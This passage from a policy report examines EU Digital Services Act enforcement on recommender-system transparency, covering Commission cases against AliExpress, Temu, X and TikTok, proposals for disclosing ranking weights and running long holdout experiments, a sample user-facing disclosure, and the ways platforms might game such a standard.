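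The third round covers 2025 and 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expects it to include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, its guidelines on protecting minors and its new rules on researchers' access to data, none of which defines a main parameter.

### What the Commission has enforced

By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Recommender systems were the second most common subject of the requests, after systemic risk. By July 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines totalling €870 million. It had also accepted binding commitments, which are promises that a company makes to settle a case and that the Commission can enforce.

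| Platform and date | Outcome | Did it concern how recommendations are explained? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, August 2024 | Commitment to withdraw a rewards programme | No |
| AliExpress, June 2025 | Commitments on six subjects | Yes, in two of the commitments |
| X, December 2025 | €120 million fine | No; it concerned advertising records, verification badges and researchers' access to data |
| TikTok, December 2025 | Commitments on advertising transparency | No |
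| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million fine | Apparently not |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million fine | No; it concerned the risk of illegal products |

The Temu case comes closest to an exception among the fines. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the Commission opened it partly over the disclosure of Temu's recommender system. But the Commission's preliminary finding of July 2025 concerned the risk of illegal products, and at that point it was still investigating the recommender system. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the company's plan to correct its violations in October.

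The AliExpress case took more than two and a half years from the first request for information to the fine. The European Commission sent the request in November 2023, opened proceedings in March 2024 and imposed the fine in July 2026. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and, according to Tech Policy Press, said the Commission had ignored the company's "sound risk management framework".

In the AliExpress case, the Commission tested the service itself. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that the tests found the recommender and advertising systems promoting illegal products to shoppers before the listings came down. The Commission was willing to judge what a recommender system did, while the largest audit firms had declined to give an opinion on that question.

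The earlier AliExpress commitments are the only final outcome that deals directly with explaining recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists two. The company must let people with and without accounts choose how far each of its recommender systems is personalised. It must also explain in plain language how it recommends products, in its terms, in its transparency centre and on the search results page. The explanation on the search results page is useful because shoppers see it while they are looking at a ranking. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on whether AliExpress complies. The published summary does not mention weights, and accepting commitments is not a ruling on what Article 27 requires.

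The open cases are unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to Isola, the November finding against TikTok's feed rests on Articles 34 and 35, which cover assessing and reducing risks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns scam advertisements. The Dutch judges who ruled against Meta did apply Article 27, but to the setting rather than the explanation.

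These priorities are defensible. Holznagel calls the rules on explanations and non-profiled feeds a "nice to have" compared with the risk rules, which can force a company to change the feed itself. But a case about a disclosure's text would be easier to investigate, and the decision easier to obey. One ruling on what "relative importance" means would also guide every platform and auditor.

### Proposals for a fixed standard

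Article 44 of the DSA already requires the Commission to support voluntary standards on several subjects, including how platforms present their main parameters.

Chapman proposes that a definition of "main parameters" explicitly cover input data, values and weights. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman works, made fuller recommendations in *Better Feeds* in March 2025. It asked platforms to publish the input data and weights behind their recommender systems, and the measures they use to judge whether a feed has long-term value for users. By this the institute means the value people would see in the feed on reflection, rather than what they click on in the moment.

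The institute also wants platforms to run long-term holdout experiments, withholding their changes from a random group of users for a year or so. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the lasting effect of the changes, which a two-week test can get wrong. In an example Meta's analysts described in 2022, sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but the loss reversed over the following year.

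In a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, Knott and colleagues similarly proposed pilot studies in which outside researchers help to choose the questions for the experiments that companies already run on their feeds. One question might be whether a version of a feed gradually leads people towards extremist material. The company would run the experiment, so users' data could stay within the company.

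Of the two proposals, publishing weights shows what a company rewards, and running experiments shows how the feed affects its users. X's release of its weights in August 2026 revealed much about what the company rewards but almost nothing about how its feed affects users.

### A disclosure for the two posts

A standard along these lines can be tried on the two invented posts. With the first set of weights, completed views supply 81 per cent of the two posts' combined points, likes 14 per cent and replies 5 per cent. If the two posts are typical of the feed, the company might tell its users this, with invented survey results and dates:

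> We rank posts mainly by how likely we think you are to watch them to the end. We predict what you will do with each new post from what you have liked, replied to and watched. A like counts 1 point, a full view 2 and a reply 10. Replies are rare, so in a typical feed 81 per cent of a post's score comes from full views, 14 per cent from likes and 5 per cent from replies. We chose these point values. Full views usually mean that a post interested you, but they also keep you here longer, which earns us more from advertising. For a year we gave some people a feed that ignores full views, and 66 per cent of them said their feed was worth their time, compared with 62 per cent of everyone else. We last changed the point values on 2 November. You can see the old ones, or switch to posts from accounts you follow, newest first.

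This takes less than a minute to read. The first two sentences take about five seconds, which matters because parents in one experiment spent a median of ten seconds on a whole policy. The invented survey result is deliberately unflattering because a standard that let companies leave out such figures would add little.

With the second set of weights (5, 1 and 0.5), likes would supply 76 per cent of the points, full views 23 per cent and replies 1 per cent, so the first sentence would have to change to "when we think you will like them". Readers could then tell the two feeds apart, which they could not do from a list of signals.

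A short reason attached to post A could read:

> We think there is a 60 per cent chance that you will watch this to the end, and a 30 per cent chance for the next post. If the chances had been equal, the next post would have come first.

This follows the EU Court of Justice's suggestion that a company might explain a decision by showing how different data would have changed it. It is also true in the example, because without the points for full views, post B wins by 0.21 to 0.20.

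The percentages don't show how much each prediction affects the order of posts. If people were equally likely to finish every post, full views would add the same points to each one and have no effect on the order. A better measure would be how often the top post changes when the company leaves out one kind of prediction. Here, leaving out full views changes the order, while leaving out likes or replies does not. An auditor could check this figure by recalculating a sample of past feeds from the company's records.

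### Cost, rigidity and gaming

The short text would cost a large platform little, because its systems already calculate the probabilities. The year-long experiment is more expensive, since engineers have to keep an old version of the feed running. Withholding a change can also be wrong, as with the safety measure that TikTok reportedly kept from some Americans, so companies would need an exception for safeguards. Smaller platforms could reasonably publish only the first paragraph, and the DSA already exempts the smallest companies from Article 27.

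Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rules that do not fit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. A fixed form with boxes for likes, replies and views would be a poor fit for a shop. It might also become useless if a language model ordered the whole feed without predicting each action separately, or if the weights differed from person to person, as they do on YouTube. The standard could avoid most of these problems by instead requiring platforms to report how much their rankings change when a group of signals is removed, which any platform can do whatever kind of model it uses.

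People who want to game the feed would learn less from this text than from X's published weights. Companies have more to gain from gaming the standard. A platform that didn't want to admit how much viewing time counts could split its viewing-time prediction into ten smaller ones, such as watching for three seconds or for half the video, so that none looked important. The standard would have to group similar predictions, and someone other than the company would have to choose the groups. Tests with simulated users can be gamed too, because a platform may treat those users differently from people, as TikTok possibly did with automated likes and follows. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years in a similar way, because their software recognised the test.

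Real feeds from the company's own records are harder to fake. Auditors have a legal right to the data they need, but they would also have to be willing to give opinions on algorithms.
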